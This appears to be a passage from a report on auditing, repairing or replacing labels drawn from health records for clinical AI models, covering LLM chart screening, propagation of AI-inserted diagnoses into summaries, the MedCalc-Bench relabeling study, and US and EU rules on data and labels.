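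A model that rarely misses a case can still save reviewers work. In Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, a small model that screened charts for infections after surgery had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 69.4%, and cut manual screening by 66%. If it performed as well on the uncoded charts in the hypothetical audit, it could screen 600 random charts and pass about 200 to the human reviewers, including all 27 expected cases. For roughly the same human effort as before, the estimated range for the number of missed patients would narrow from 220–770 to about 290–600. The reviewers would also have to read some of the charts that the model cleared, because its sensitivity could be lower for another disease.

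*Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* points out that good agreement on each note does not guarantee a fair selection of patients. A program has more chances to find a disease in people with many notes. The review recommends that researchers report how they sampled documents, how many cases the program missed and whether the program works at other institutions.

Doctors and language models read the same flawed notes. If both read the copied line about stopping dobutamine, both may conclude that the patient is off the drug, and their agreement will count in the model's favor. An audit of labels from notes therefore needs evidence from outside the notes, such as the medication record or the original laboratory result.

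AI-written notes could add errors that AI reviewers then repeat. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, used one language model to insert an unsupported possible diagnosis into hospital records, then had other models summarize the patient's stay. The main model repeated the inserted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it commonly occurs alongside the patient's main disease and in 16.1% when it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

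The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed. That caution may be lost in coding, because the models were writing part of a discharge summary, where US coders treat a "probable" diagnosis as established. The experiment is limited because the insertions were artificial and a clinician judged only 14 of the 24 he reviewed to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 still reached the summary, and he thought five could prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

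### Keeping, repairing or replacing the label

Whether a label is good enough depends on what the model will be used for. A code that misses 40% of cases may still work for ranking patients, but not for finding undiagnosed patients if it mostly misses people who avoid doctors.

Sometimes the audit supports the original label. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* compared diagnosis codes with a language model for finding eosinophilic esophagitis, an inflammation of the food pipe. In the development data, the model's diagnosis had an F1 score of 0.86 and the codes had 0.80. In the validation data, the model's diagnosis scored 0.86 and the codes 0.91, a difference that could be due to chance. The codes had a PPV of 97% and a sensitivity of 86%, so a team with those results would have little reason to replace the codes.

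If errors are frequent but their rates are similar across groups, the team can correct for them during training, as in the preterm-birth study. If the rates differ between groups, the team can look for a second source that covers the gaps, or mark doubtful patients as unknown instead of healthy. When the entry records the wrong event, such as a click on an alert instead of the alert's relevance, correction is unlikely to help. The team then needs a new label, or it can keep the entry and describe the model as a predictor of who will receive a diagnosis.

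Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest recent test of repairing labels in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They audited MedCalc-Bench, a public dataset that pairs patient descriptions with medical risk scores. Its labels were scores that scripts had calculated from facts extracted by older language models.

The audit had three stages:

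- Five runs of a newer language model checked each of the 1,047 test labels and the facts behind it. The researchers treated a label as a likely error if at least four runs objected.
- Another five runs calculated each score from the patient description without seeing the original label. The researchers accepted a new label if at least four runs agreed.
- Physicians calculated the scores for 50 examples with large disagreements, in most cases without seeing either label.

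The researchers concluded that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the description. On the 50 examples, the new labels matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time, and the original labels matched them 20% of the time. These two figures don't apply to the whole dataset, because the researchers chose examples on which the original and new labels disagreed. The method also can't find errors that both sets of labels share.

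They then trained the same model on each set of labels. The one trained on the new labels scored 13.5 percentage points higher on physician-labeled examples (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 16.6). This is good evidence that systematic label errors can harm training and that correcting them can help, even when a quarter of the new labels on the hardest cases may be wrong. But the task required treating the patient description as true, so recalculating a score from a note can't correct an outdated statement in the note.

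A label that passes an audit can fail later, so the team should repeat the quick checks after every change in software, menus or payment rules, and have reviewers read a small random sample each year.

### What guidelines and laws require

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, researchers should define the outcome used as the label, explain why they chose it, and state how and when they assessed it, including whether the assessment was consistent across social and demographic groups. If the assessment involves judgment, they should describe the assessors' qualifications. The checklist covers only reporting, so a paper that clearly describes a poor label can still comply.

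US rules will soon require less of developers whose certified health record software offers predictive tools. Since January 2025, these developers have had to give users 31 facts about each tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's intended use, the data it learned from and how its developers validated it. They have also had to apply risk management to the tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal office that runs the certification program, removes both requirements. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements still apply in early December.

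Nonalgorithmic reports the office's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the information, compliance was costly, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change. Some argued that the information was always meant for the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not for clinicians at the bedside. That objection is strong for labels, because a doctor looking at a risk score can do little about its training data, while a purchasing committee can refuse the product. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

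Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many medical models. It requires developers to manage how they collect, label and clean data, and to state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. Datasets must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. A developer who uses a billing code as the label for a disease would have to state and defend the assumption that the code shows who has the disease. The article does not set a minimum sensitivity for labels or require a chart review.

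These duties do not yet apply. In 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the act and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The later date covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, which is how most medical software would come under the high-risk rules. Mills reports that the data governance duties for the listed uses did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

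Until then, buyers may have to ask for the information themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises US hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and again with every model update. A hospital could also ask for the exact rule that turned records into labels, the label's sensitivity and PPV against a named reference standard, and both figures for each major patient group.
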